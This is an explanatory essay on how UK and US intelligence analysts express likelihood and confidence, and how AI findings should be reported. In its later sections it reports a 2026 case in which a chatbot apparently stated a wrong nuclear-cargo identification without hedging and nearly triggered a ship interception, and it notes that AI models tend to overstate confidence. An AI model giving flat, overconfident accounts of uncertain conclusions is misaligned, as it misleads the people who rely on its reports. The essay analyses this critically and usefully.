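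The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) lists the reforms that followed. JIC assessments gained an "Assessment Base" box showing how much intelligence and other information they drew on. If members couldn't agree, the chairman would record the dissent in the assessment itself. The government also circulated a confidential guide to the limits of intelligence among the people who read it, and created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to improve methods and training. That post is now the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), and the UK's current scale of likelihood is named after it.

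### The UK's two scales

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the PHIA Probability Yardstick, which has seven bands. The United States has a similar scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analytic work.

| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
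| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The top band stops short of 100% in both countries, so an analyst who follows either scale can't present a judgement as a certainty. An analyst can still state facts flatly. In Kent's example, a briefing officer with photographs of an airfield can say that its longest runway is 10,000 feet, but he should call it "almost certainly" a military airfield, because the evidence for that is circumstantial. When a chatbot tells the tenant "You have 28 days", the sentence is as unqualified as the one about the runway, although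 the system has not checked anything equivalent to the photographs.

The UK bands have gaps between them, perhaps to discourage arguments about whether a judgement is 20% or 21%. Because of these gaps, no UK term covers exactly 50%, the chance of a fair coin landing heads. The two countries also use some words differently, so a 42% chance is "unlikely" in the US and a "realistic possibility" in the UK.

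The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look more precise than it is. The scale is also meant to stop analysts from avoiding a judgement with sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen".

Alongside the likelihood, analysts give an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. They consider three criteria:

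- **Information base:** the information and sources behind the assessment.
- **Analytical rigour:** how analysts examined that information.
- **Complexity and volatility:** how the subject affects the assessment, including how quickly the situation is changing.

The published guidance doesn't explain how analysts combine the three into one rating. Two judgements could both be rated "low" for different reasons, one because an informant may be lying and the other because the situation changes every day. Analysts therefore also write down where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. This explanation is probably more useful to a decision-maker than the rating, because it shows whether waiting for more information would help.

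### Confidence without a definition

Butler noted that American estimates sometimes stated degrees of confidence, and thought this might keep readers from taking judgements as more certain than they were. But the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons also stated confidence in its judgements, and it was badly wrong. According to a study of confidence levels released in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), that estimate didn't explain what its confidence language meant.

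The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it, but it didn't define the levels. Most agencies agreed to use high, moderate and low, and all of them gave most weight to the quality of their sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them. As a result, one agency could report "high confidence" and another "moderate confidence" based on the same evidence.

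Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow sentences that combined a likelihood with a confidence level. In 2013 a senior official, Robert Cardillo, issued guidance that separated the two, and the 2015 version of Directive 203 barred analysts from combining them in one sentence. The confusion continued, and the ODNI study describes several further guidance notes, as recent as December 2018, along with what looks like a habit of choosing "moderate" for most reports. If nearly every report gets the same rating, the rating helps readers distinguish between reports about as little as a standing disclaimer would.

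The study proposes four options: give clearer guidance, make the levels more rigorous, replace them, or change nothing. It uses information only up to April 2019, so practice may have improved since.

### "Highly likely" with low confidence

Suppose analysts are asked whether a country will close its border within a month. Their only informant reports that the order has been given. They put the chance that he has the access he claims at 80%. If he does, they would put the chance of closure at 95%. If he doesn't, they would fall back on 45%. The overall chance of closure is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%.

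In UK terms, the report might read: "It is highly likely that the border will close within a month. Our confidence is low because this rests on one source whose access we haven't confirmed." The judgement would rise to "almost certain" if a check confirmed the source's access, and fall to "realistic possibility" if it showed he had none.

If the 85% came instead from records showing that the border closed in 34 of the last 40 winters, analysts could be much more confident in it.

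Whether the low confidence matters depends on the decision. Suppose a minister can fly supplies in now for £3 million, and a closure would cost £5 million if she hasn't. She should fly them in if the chance of closure is above 60%. At 85%, doing so saves an expected £1.25 million. But suppose she could check the informant first, with a 20% chance that the probability would fall to 45% and she could call off the flights. Her expected cost would then be 0.8 × £3 million + 0.2 × £2.25 million = £2.85 million instead of £3 million, so the check is worth up to £150,000. If the flights cost only £1 million, she should order them whenever the chance of closure is above 20%. The check couldn't change her decision, so she could ignore the confidence rating.

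The ODNI study calls it "nonsensical" to judge with low confidence that an event will "almost certainly" happen. This is nearly right if low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the judgement. An estimate of 97% leaves only 3 points of doubt, but a 10% chance that a check would lower the estimate to 50% would add 5 points by itself, so the analyst should not have said 97%. An estimate of 97% allows at most a 6% chance of such a drop, while an estimate of 85% allows up to 30%, which is much more compatible with low confidence.

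But if confidence describes only the quality of the sources, the combination can make sense. An agency with no informants in a foreign capital can still be almost certain that the president will be in office tomorrow, because a president is unlikely to lose office on any given day. Analysts who disagree about whether the combination makes sense may be using different definitions of confidence.

### What readers make of the words

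Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested the UK terms on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group. Each link had a label, such as "unlikely", and participants marked how likely each person was to be associated with the group.

| Term | UK range | Median reading |
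| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | 10% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | 60% |
| Likely | About 55–75% | 70% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | 95% |

The median reading fell within the UK range for five of the seven terms and far outside it for the other two. "Remote chance" is the lowest term on the scale, but participants typically took it to be as likely as "unlikely" and three times as likely as "highly unlikely". Individual readings ran from 5% to 65%. An analyst who uses the phrase for a 3% risk of an attack could easily alarm the reader.

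"Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", and it was misunderstood in 2025 much as "serious possibility" was in 1951. Participants typically read it as more likely than not, while UK analysts are supposed to use it to mean less likely than not. Alan Barnes had already banned the phrase in the Canadian intelligence unit he ran. Dhami and colleagues recommend that the UK drop it.

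The participants were reading English as a foreign language, which may explain part of the problem. But Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which British and Canadian analysts also overestimated "remote chance". The participants also had no table of definitions, which readers of real reports may have. A table would probably help somewhat, since printing the range beside the word helped readers of the climate panel's statements. In other fields, tables and pop-up definitions have helped only moderately, partly because some readers don't use them.

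The same participants also read two charts that showed likelihood without words, one by the darkness of its lines and the other by their thickness. To see what people would assume, the researchers didn't explain which end of the scale meant "likely". Most took darker lines (81%) and thicker lines (93%) to mean a higher probability.

A sensitivity score of 1 means that readings rose exactly in step with the intended probabilities, and a score of 0 means that they didn't follow the probabilities at all. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, and only the difference between words and thickness was significant. When the same item appeared twice, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Participants disagreed with one another in all three formats, with the highest and lowest readings of a typical item more than 50 points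 apart.

These results aren't strong evidence for replacing words with shading, but they don't rule it out, because people had used words all their lives but had no key to the lines. Dhami and colleagues suggest shading the words that express likelihood in written reports, but they didn't test that combination. They also left out numbers, the obvious alternative, because intelligence agencies have been so reluctant to use them.

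### Words against numbers

Those who prefer words argue that numbers look more precise than the evidence justifies, make some readers uncomfortable, and feel less natural than words. Supporters of using numbers include Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, whose account of analytic confidence the first section described, and David Mandel, a psychologist who has studied Canadian analysts. Mandel and Dhami attribute the agencies' resistance to numbers partly to misconceptions about probability and partly to a belief that analysis is an art.

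An analyst can answer the complaint about precision by giving a range. "Between 55% and 70%" is no more precise than "likely", and readers don't have to look up what it means. Numbers also express small risks better than words do, because a reader who sees "3%" will not take it for 30%.

Probability words are especially awkward when a judgement has several parts. Suppose an attack requires three things to go right, each "likely" and independent of the others. If "likely" means 55%, the chance of all three is 0.55³, or about 17%, which is "highly unlikely". If it means 75%, the chance is about 42%, a "realistic possibility". A reader given only the words can't know which is meant. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which analysts asked to combine such phrases guessed and became less accurate. They also note that readers may take a phrase as an implied recommendation, which analysts try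 to avoid.

A larger test used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 of the project's numerical forecasts to coarser scales, including one with seven bands like those in Directive 203. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate on average, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. At least some people can therefore make meaningful distinctions between probabilities within the same band.

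A former US analyst draws the opposite lesson in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The analyst wrote or edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 scale. The article proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that no human can forecast other people's behaviour to within 5 percentage points. Five of the seven US bands are 10 to 25 points wide, so the directive doesn't require that precision. The low use of the scale is more troubling, even if it is only one person's recollection. Analysts evidently still used the scale's terms "likely" and "unlikely" without having its ranges in mind, so a reader who looked up the official meaning would find a range that the writer hadn't intended.

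An analyst could write "70%" as carelessly as "likely", but numbers would make careless estimates easier to detect, because anyone could compare the 70% forecasts with what happened. The evidence favours using numbers, either alone or beside the words, for judgements about whether an event will happen.

### Are analysts well calibrated?

A common vocabulary doesn't help analysts decide how likely something is. Isaksen and McNaught, in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, point out that analysts have no established method for arriving at a probability. They interviewed 10 Norwegian decision-makers, mostly generals or admirals, and eight analysts, and found that both groups generally had trouble thinking about uncertainty analytically. The sample was small, but the participants were experienced and worked with uncertain reports for a living.

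Researchers who have scored analysts' forecasts, however, have found encouraging results. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened, and found very good calibration and discrimination. Senior analysts showed better discrimination than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions.

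Analysts erred mostly by being underconfident. They put their probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. They may have feared blame for a confident mistake more than they expected credit for a bold success. In principle, this is easy to correct. If events that a unit puts at 75% happen 90% of the time, an editor with the records could raise the figure. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the forecasts this way substantially reduced the underconfidence.

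When an intelligence analyst calls something "highly likely", the phrase usually understates the chances. AI models mostly err in the other direction, by overstating them, so a reader who assumes a chatbot is as cautious as an analyst would trust it too much.

The Canadian result may not apply to other agencies, because Barnes had his analysts work with numerical probabilities, which few units do. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of using numbers from those of experience, good management or easier questions.

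### What training has achieved

Experiments that assign people to training at random give better evidence. The Good Judgment Project gave some of its forecasters a course on probability that took less than an hour. It covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened, averaging several estimates and looking for evidence against one's own view. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who took the course had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't, in each of four years.

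A 10% improvement is modest, since it would take a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, but it is impressive for an hour's training, especially as it lasted for the months of each tournament. Conditions were favourable, though, because the forecasters were volunteers who liked such questions, every question had a definite answer by a set date, and they could see their scores. Analysts often wait years to learn whether they were right, if they learn at all.

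Brief instruction has also helped working analysts, at least immediately afterwards. In *Instruction in Information Structuring Improves Bayesian Judgment in Intelligence Analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts problems that required combining statistics, taught them to lay out the information more clearly, and then gave them similar problems. Their probability estimates became more consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

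Other training has failed. Many agencies teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list rival explanations and mark which evidence fits each one. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who hadn't, and the trained group was slightly less accurate. A statistical correction, which made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

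Lessons in handling probabilities have improved people's probability estimates, but a lesson in sorting evidence, which sounds just as sensible, has not. Agencies can't assume that a technique works because experienced analysts recommend it.

### From intelligence to AI advice

No published experiment seems to have had people take a course like these and then judge answers from an AI system. Some of the lessons ought to help, though. For example, a tenant who has learned to start from how often similar claims are right might ask how often chatbots get legal deadlines wrong before she considers how convincing a particular answer sounds.

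But the courses teach people to produce their own estimates, usually when asked for a probability. The tenant has to evaluate someone else's answer, and the wording "You have 28 days" doesn't indicate that it is an estimate. A trained forecaster who would never give 100% to an election result might still write the 28 days in a diary without questioning the figure.

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from studies of short tutorials about AI. A study by He and colleagues, whose finding that overconfident people ignore good AI advice was discussed earlier, tested a tutorial that showed people where AI advice had gone wrong. It made the 249 participants better at judging their own performance. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves may have relied on it less appropriately as a result. The same lesson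 probably can't suit both groups, since the first needs to defer to the AI more and the second may already doubt the wrong things.

A tutorial that only shows an AI system making mistakes has the same weakness as a standing disclaimer. The forecasting experiments suggest a different exercise, in which users could estimate the probability that each of 50 AI answers in their own field is right, immediately see which were, and learn which kinds they had trusted too much. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected twice as many wrong answers when they received money and immediate feedback, so the exercise seems worth testing, ideally with a second set of answers a month later to see whether any improvement lasts.

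## How should an AI system's uncertainty be carried into an intelligence report?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that the military had planned to intercept the ship because of it. In Hindustan Times' retelling, *US military AI blunder*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

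| Step | What CNN's sources described | What the public accounts leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest | Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related | Whether it expressed any doubt, and what the cargo really was |
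| Drafting | The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | Whether the analyst checked the sources first |
| Distribution | The report circulated within the military | Whether it gave a likelihood or a confidence rating |
| Preparation | The military moved to intercept the ship | How likely the officials thought the claim was |
| Review | Officials examined the report shortly before the operation and found the error | What prompted them to look |

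The story rests on anonymous sources. Four described the move to intercept the ship, and two described the preparations to board. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official neither confirms nor denies the story. The official declines to discuss specific intelligence reports and says the department is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously.

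Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* has a headline about "nuclear arms on board", but the false claim was about components. In Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst enters the intelligence into the chatbot, whereas in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* the analyst asks the chatbot about it. The second difference matters because an analyst who had pasted in the intelligence would have had it open to compare with the answer.

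### Where the doubt may have gone

It is tempting to read this as a case of a lost caveat, like the tenant's 28 days on their way into the caseworker's letter. That may be what happened, but it is an inference. The public facts fit at least three explanations:

- The chatbot hedged, and the hedge disappeared when the analyst had AI write the report. A report format that keeps such doubts would have helped.
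- The chatbot gave a flat answer. There was then no caveat to lose, and somebody had to judge the claim by checking it against the sources.
- The report gave a low confidence rating, and its readers prepared to act anyway. That could even have been sensible, since getting a boarding party ready costs much less than boarding, and the officials did check before the operation went ahead.

It seems at least as likely that an AI system will express no uncertainty in its answer as that its uncertainty will be lost when the report is written. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, and commercial models have often stated very high confidence in wrong answers.

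Using AI to draft the report probably did harm in any case. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating a standard intelligence report as reliable. Readers will therefore assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Writing the report themselves also makes analysts decide which source supports each sentence, and that check is lost when AI writes it.

CNN describes a chatbot that combined real sources and reached a wrong conclusion, which sounds more like a misreading than a hallucination, the term several outlets use. An analyst can find out whether a chatbot has invented an intercept by asking to see it. To catch a misreading, somebody has to read the intercept, because it will exist and the citation will look fine.

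### Officials who knew that AI was involved

The officials in a British study were much more suspicious. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how analysts should present AI findings to ministers and senior civil servants. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Another 16 senior officials discussed how to respond to an imagined crisis in a tabletop exercise.

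In the election security exercise, the officials received assessments based on the invented output of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. They scrutinised the AI findings much more than officials usually do other intelligence, and all of them were uncomfortable with models whose workings nobody could interpret. They wanted confirmation from other sources, including secret ones.

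They also generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered an AI finding a good reason to investigate, but not enough by itself for high-stakes action.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, people who consulted an assistant adopted about 80% of its wrong answers. Several differences could explain why the officials were much more careful. They were discussing a decision in a group, with a technical expert in the room, while Shaw and Nave's participants solved puzzles alone. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. And they took part no later than January 2024, when AI was less familiar. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as they got used to it.

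One exercise with sixteen people can't show how officials behave in general. It also had no group that received the same findings from a human source, so the comparison with other intelligence rests on what the researchers considered typical. The exercise didn't measure whether the officials could tell right AI findings from wrong ones.

The two cases are compatible if people are wary of findings they know involved AI but trust the same findings in a familiar format. The US officials seem to have learned about the chatbot only when they reviewed the report. But the British study did not cover operational decisions such as boarding a ship, only strategic ones, so the officers planning the operation might have reacted differently even to a clear label.

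### From error rates to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose a chain that turns what is known about an AI model into the words of a report:

1. The analyst starts with technical measurements, such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data. Two common measurements are precision, the share of a classifier's alerts that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it catches.
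2. The analyst reduces these to two: the model's accuracy and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. The analyst combines accuracy and consistency into one rating of "statistical confidence".
4. That rating helps the analyst choose the likelihood term and write the statement of analytic confidence, using the UK's existing scales.

The aim is to spare busy decision-makers the technical detail. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if its readers needed any skill to interpret it. The analyst is still responsible for evaluating the measurements and allowing for the model's limits.

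Suppose a classifier looks for social media accounts run by a foreign state. It correctly labels 95% of the foreign-run accounts and 95% of the genuine ones. It examines 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are foreign-run.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign-run | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All accounts | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts are foreign-run, or about 16%. The classifier makes mistakes on just 5% of genuine accounts, but there are 99 times as many of those. In general:

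chance that an alert is right = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of cases that are real, here 1%. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16.

The classifier is 95% accurate, and if it has scored 95% in every test, it is also very consistent, so its statistical confidence would presumably be high. An analyst who took this to mean that a flagged account was 95% likely to be foreign-run would write "almost certain". The actual probability is 16%, for which the UK term is "highly unlikely", five steps lower on a seven-term scale.

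### What the rating hides

The same 95% is too high for the alerts and too low for the 9,410 accounts that the classifier doesn't flag, of which 99.95% are genuine. A higher accuracy score also doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and useless.

A rating of the model alone can't fix this, because the chance that an alert is right also depends on the base rate where the model is used. The table shows the same classifier at different base rates.

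| Share of cases that are real | Chance that an alert is right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

Developers often test classifiers on sets in which half of the cases are positive, because positive cases are scarce and such a set uses them efficiently. If a classifier that flags ships carrying parts for a nuclear weapon had a precision of 95% on such a test, an analyst could copy that figure into an assessment without noticing that it doesn't apply to ships outside the test. If one ship in 10,000 carried such parts, more than 99% of the classifier's alerts would be false.

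Analysts often don't know the base rate either. If it could be from 0.5% to 2%, the chance that an alert is right could be from 9% to 28%. This uncertainty is a good reason for lower analytic confidence, but a rating of the model's accuracy and consistency would not reflect it.

The chain also combines two measurements, precision and consistency, into one rating, which is then used to help choose both a likelihood and a level of analytic confidence. Suppose 70% of one system's alerts are right every month, while a second system averages 90% but drops to 75% in some months. With no other evidence, an alert from the first might justify "likely" with high confidence, and an alert from the second "highly likely" with lower confidence. Yet both systems could score "moderate" on a single scale, and an analyst who saw only that word couldn't tell them apart. It would be better to let precision inform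 the likelihood and consistency inform the analytic confidence.

Past consistency is also limited evidence of how a system will perform now. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from their training data. A system that performed steadily until last year's election may do badly at this one if the people running the accounts have changed their methods.

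Hughes and colleagues do want analysts to have the error rates, precision and recall, and they say only that the final rating should contribute to the wording. A careful analyst with all these measurements could still arrive at 16%. AI can be used both in producing a finding and in writing the assessment. The danger is greater when one agency runs the model and another writes the assessment, because an analyst who receives a finding marked "high statistical confidence" may be unable to recover the measurements behind it.

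The classifier is still useful. Checking all 10,000 accounts at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, while checking only the 590 alerts would take 98 hours and find 95 of the 100 foreign-run accounts. Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts who refuse to use AI may fail their duty to cover the available information, and this time saving supports their argument. On these numbers, the officials in the exercise were also right to treat an alert as a reason to look further.

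They were also right to want confirmation. If a second classifier of the same quality made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 of the 95 foreign-run accounts that the first had flagged, and about 25 of the 495 genuine ones. An account flagged by both would then have a 78% chance of being foreign-run. But if the second classifier had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes, it would flag all 590 accounts again, and each would still have a 16% chance of being foreign-run. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of several models, but this helps only to the extent that the models make different errors.

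### Can layers of detail restore it?

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. The main report should be clear to readers without technical knowledge, and information about the system's performance and limits should be available on request, perhaps in an annex.

An annex would preserve the error rates, but mostly for people who already suspect they need them. Only a minority of the officials in the exercise asked for extra technical detail. Those with technical expertise, whom an annex would have helped, led the conversation, and others were left out of parts of it. One official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

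An official who reads "high confidence" on the first page has little reason to request the annex, so any number that could change the decision has to be on the first page. For the flagged account, the main report could read:

"An automated system flagged this account as foreign-run. We expect about one in six such flags to be right, and nobody has yet checked this one."

Anyone can understand that, and it is hardly longer than a rating. The annex could then give the recall, the false alarm rate, the assumed base rate and the date of the last test. An official with technical knowledge might rightly ask how the analysts estimated the base rate, but other readers could avoid a serious mistake without asking.

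The study also recommends short expert briefings just before important meetings when AI findings support the main judgements. These would draw on the government's network of scientific advisers and would be optional, out of respect for officials' time. However, the officials who most need a briefing may not know that they need it. A five-minute briefing on how analysts identified a ship's cargo should probably be compulsory before officials make a decision as grave as whether to board another power's ship.

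### A chatbot without an error rate

The chain suits a classifier that does the same job thousands of times. The analyst in the ship case asked a chatbot one question about one ship, and there may have been no error rate for that task. A chatbot's score on general knowledge questions would be weak evidence of how well it combines a manifest with intercepts. The model could give a confidence figure, but it would be hard to trust without a record of the model's accuracy on similar questions.

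A unit could build such a record by giving the chatbot the documents on 50 past shipments whose contents the unit later confirmed, and counting the correct identifications. If the chatbot got 45 right, the unit could estimate its accuracy on ordinary cargo at about 90%, though with only 50 cases the true rate could easily be as low as 80%. The unit would learn little about the chatbot's accuracy on nuclear components, because few or none of the 50 shipments would contain any. A finding of nuclear components could start a war, so the unit would still have to check each one by hand.

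The other solution is to treat the chatbot as a tool for reading sources. The analyst looks for the document that identifies the cargo and rates that document in the normal way. If an intercept identifies the part, the report can cite it and leave the chatbot out of the reasoning. If no document does, the identification is an inference, and the analyst has to decide whether to defend it.

An interviewee told Hughes and colleagues something similar. The interviewee thought analysts could use a language model only if it cited its sources accurately enough for them to verify. Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time that AI saves. That objection is fair for most chatbot output, but few sentences in a report could prompt a decision to launch aircraft, and an analyst can check those first.

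### When should a report mention AI?

Participants in the British study generally agreed that most reports need only state that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues add that some uses don't need a label. If an analyst used AI only to help corroborate a source, mentioning it could burden the reader with irrelevant detail. Describing a tool at length might also lead decision-makers to give it too much weight, or to dismiss a good finding because a different AI system had recently made the news for a mistake. Such dismissals have presumably become more likely since the story about the ship.

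As AI use becomes more common, readers will learn less from a general statement that a report used it. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months. If nearly every report carries the words "AI was used in preparing this report", they will be like the standing notice that appears under every chatbot answer.

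A better test is whether a judgement would have to change if the AI output were wrong. If translation software got a greeting wrong, a report on troop movements would not change. But the cargo identification was the whole basis for intercepting the ship, so the report would have needed a sentence such as "The cargo identification comes from a chatbot's reading of the manifest and intercepts, and no analyst has confirmed it." A reader could then ask for somebody to confirm it.

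The test would not require a label for the second use of AI, drafting the report, if a person had checked the text against the sources. Without that check, the software could have introduced an error into any sentence, so the label should cover the whole report.

The United States briefly had such a rule. The framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum. The word "solely" weakened the rule, because an agency could argue that the ship report was exempt because it used real intercepts and an analyst had sent it out. A rule covering any judgement that depends on AI output would leave less room for that argument.

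### Training analysts and decision-makers

Hughes and colleagues recommend that the UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy identify the training that analysts need. They want analysts to learn how to question AI systems and evaluate the answers, and to practise in simulations where mistakes do no harm. They also recommend introductory briefings for ministers, officials and their staff on how AI works and how agencies test it. The researchers point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and charts, according to evidence heard by the public inquiry.

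The lesson about base rates may be the most useful for both groups, because it is short and Mandel's study of working analysts suggests it can be taught. Counting flagged accounts in a table is much easier than working with percentages. A decision-maker who remembered only to ask "How many of these alerts turn out to be right?" would avoid the worst mistake.

The study is less convincing when it says that training should build decision-makers' trust in assessments that use AI, and that briefings may become unnecessary as people grow more comfortable. People can grow more comfortable without the system getting any better, as apparently happened with the artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". The officials in the exercise had good reason to ask questions, and training should help them ask better ones. An agency should drop the briefings only if its records show that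 decision-makers can tell good AI findings from bad ones without being briefed.

Simple warnings are easier to teach. By 2024, thousands of US analysts were using Osiris, a chatbot built by the CIA. The agency's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend" (Fortune, 2024). This warning is memorable and might stop someone from believing everything a model says. But like any standing disclaimer, it can't help an analyst decide which answers to check. Osiris also produced annotated summaries of public information, and the annotations were probably more helpful, if analysts followed them.

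Training does little for analysts who have no time to apply it. In Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, some longer-serving intelligence officials say AI has put pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources thought that analysts, especially young ones, trusted the tools too readily. These are impressions from unnamed officials, and older colleagues often make such criticisms of younger ones. But if the pressure is real, a unit that wants its analysts to check AI findings will have to accept fewer reports from them.

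### Standards in Britain and the United States

Hughes and colleagues mainly proposed that the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment write guidance on AI. It would standardise the terms for AI-related limits and set the threshold for telling decision-makers that analysts had used AI. They also proposed an accreditation programme requiring AI systems to meet minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency. Each organisation would then test whether an accredited system suited a particular problem. For the classifier, this test matters more than accreditation, because the base rate depends on the problem and general accreditation cannot account for it.

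An analyst can apply the UK's three criteria for analytic confidence to AI output, although none of them is specific to AI. A chatbot's summary of ten intercepts leaves the information base at ten intercepts, and it weakens the analytical rigour if nobody has checked it. An analyst who counted an unchecked summary as an eleventh source would raise the confidence rating when it should fall.

The United States has pushed harder to adopt AI than to standardise how people check it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and remove bureaucratic barriers. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

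Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. On a natural reading, that covers a chatbot used to identify a ship's cargo, so the ship report may have broken the directive, depending on what readers were told. A revision could remove any doubt by naming AI systems and requiring analysts to identify the judgements that depend on them. The four-band likelihood scale proposed in The Cipher Brief wouldn't address this, because it only improves how a probability is worded and someone still has to estimate it first.

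Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes a letter in which three Democratic senators ask Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence for stricter standards, which would ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Their concern is reasonable, but no agency could meet that standard. If careful checking left a 1% chance of such an error in each report, an agency that issued 1,000 reports would still expect about ten to contain one. Nobody demands that human informants never be wrong, and analysts handle that risk by stating how much they trust each one. A rule against any AI error might also tempt analysts to hide their use of AI.

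The letter also mentions public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. If so, a confidence score might not have helped, since a system can read an old map correctly and give the result a high score. The date of the data would have been a more useful caveat.

Neither failure has been independently confirmed, and the senators want inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate both. In the ship case, investigators would look first at the chatbot's original answer. If it contained a hedge, they could compare it with the finished report to see where the hedge was lost.
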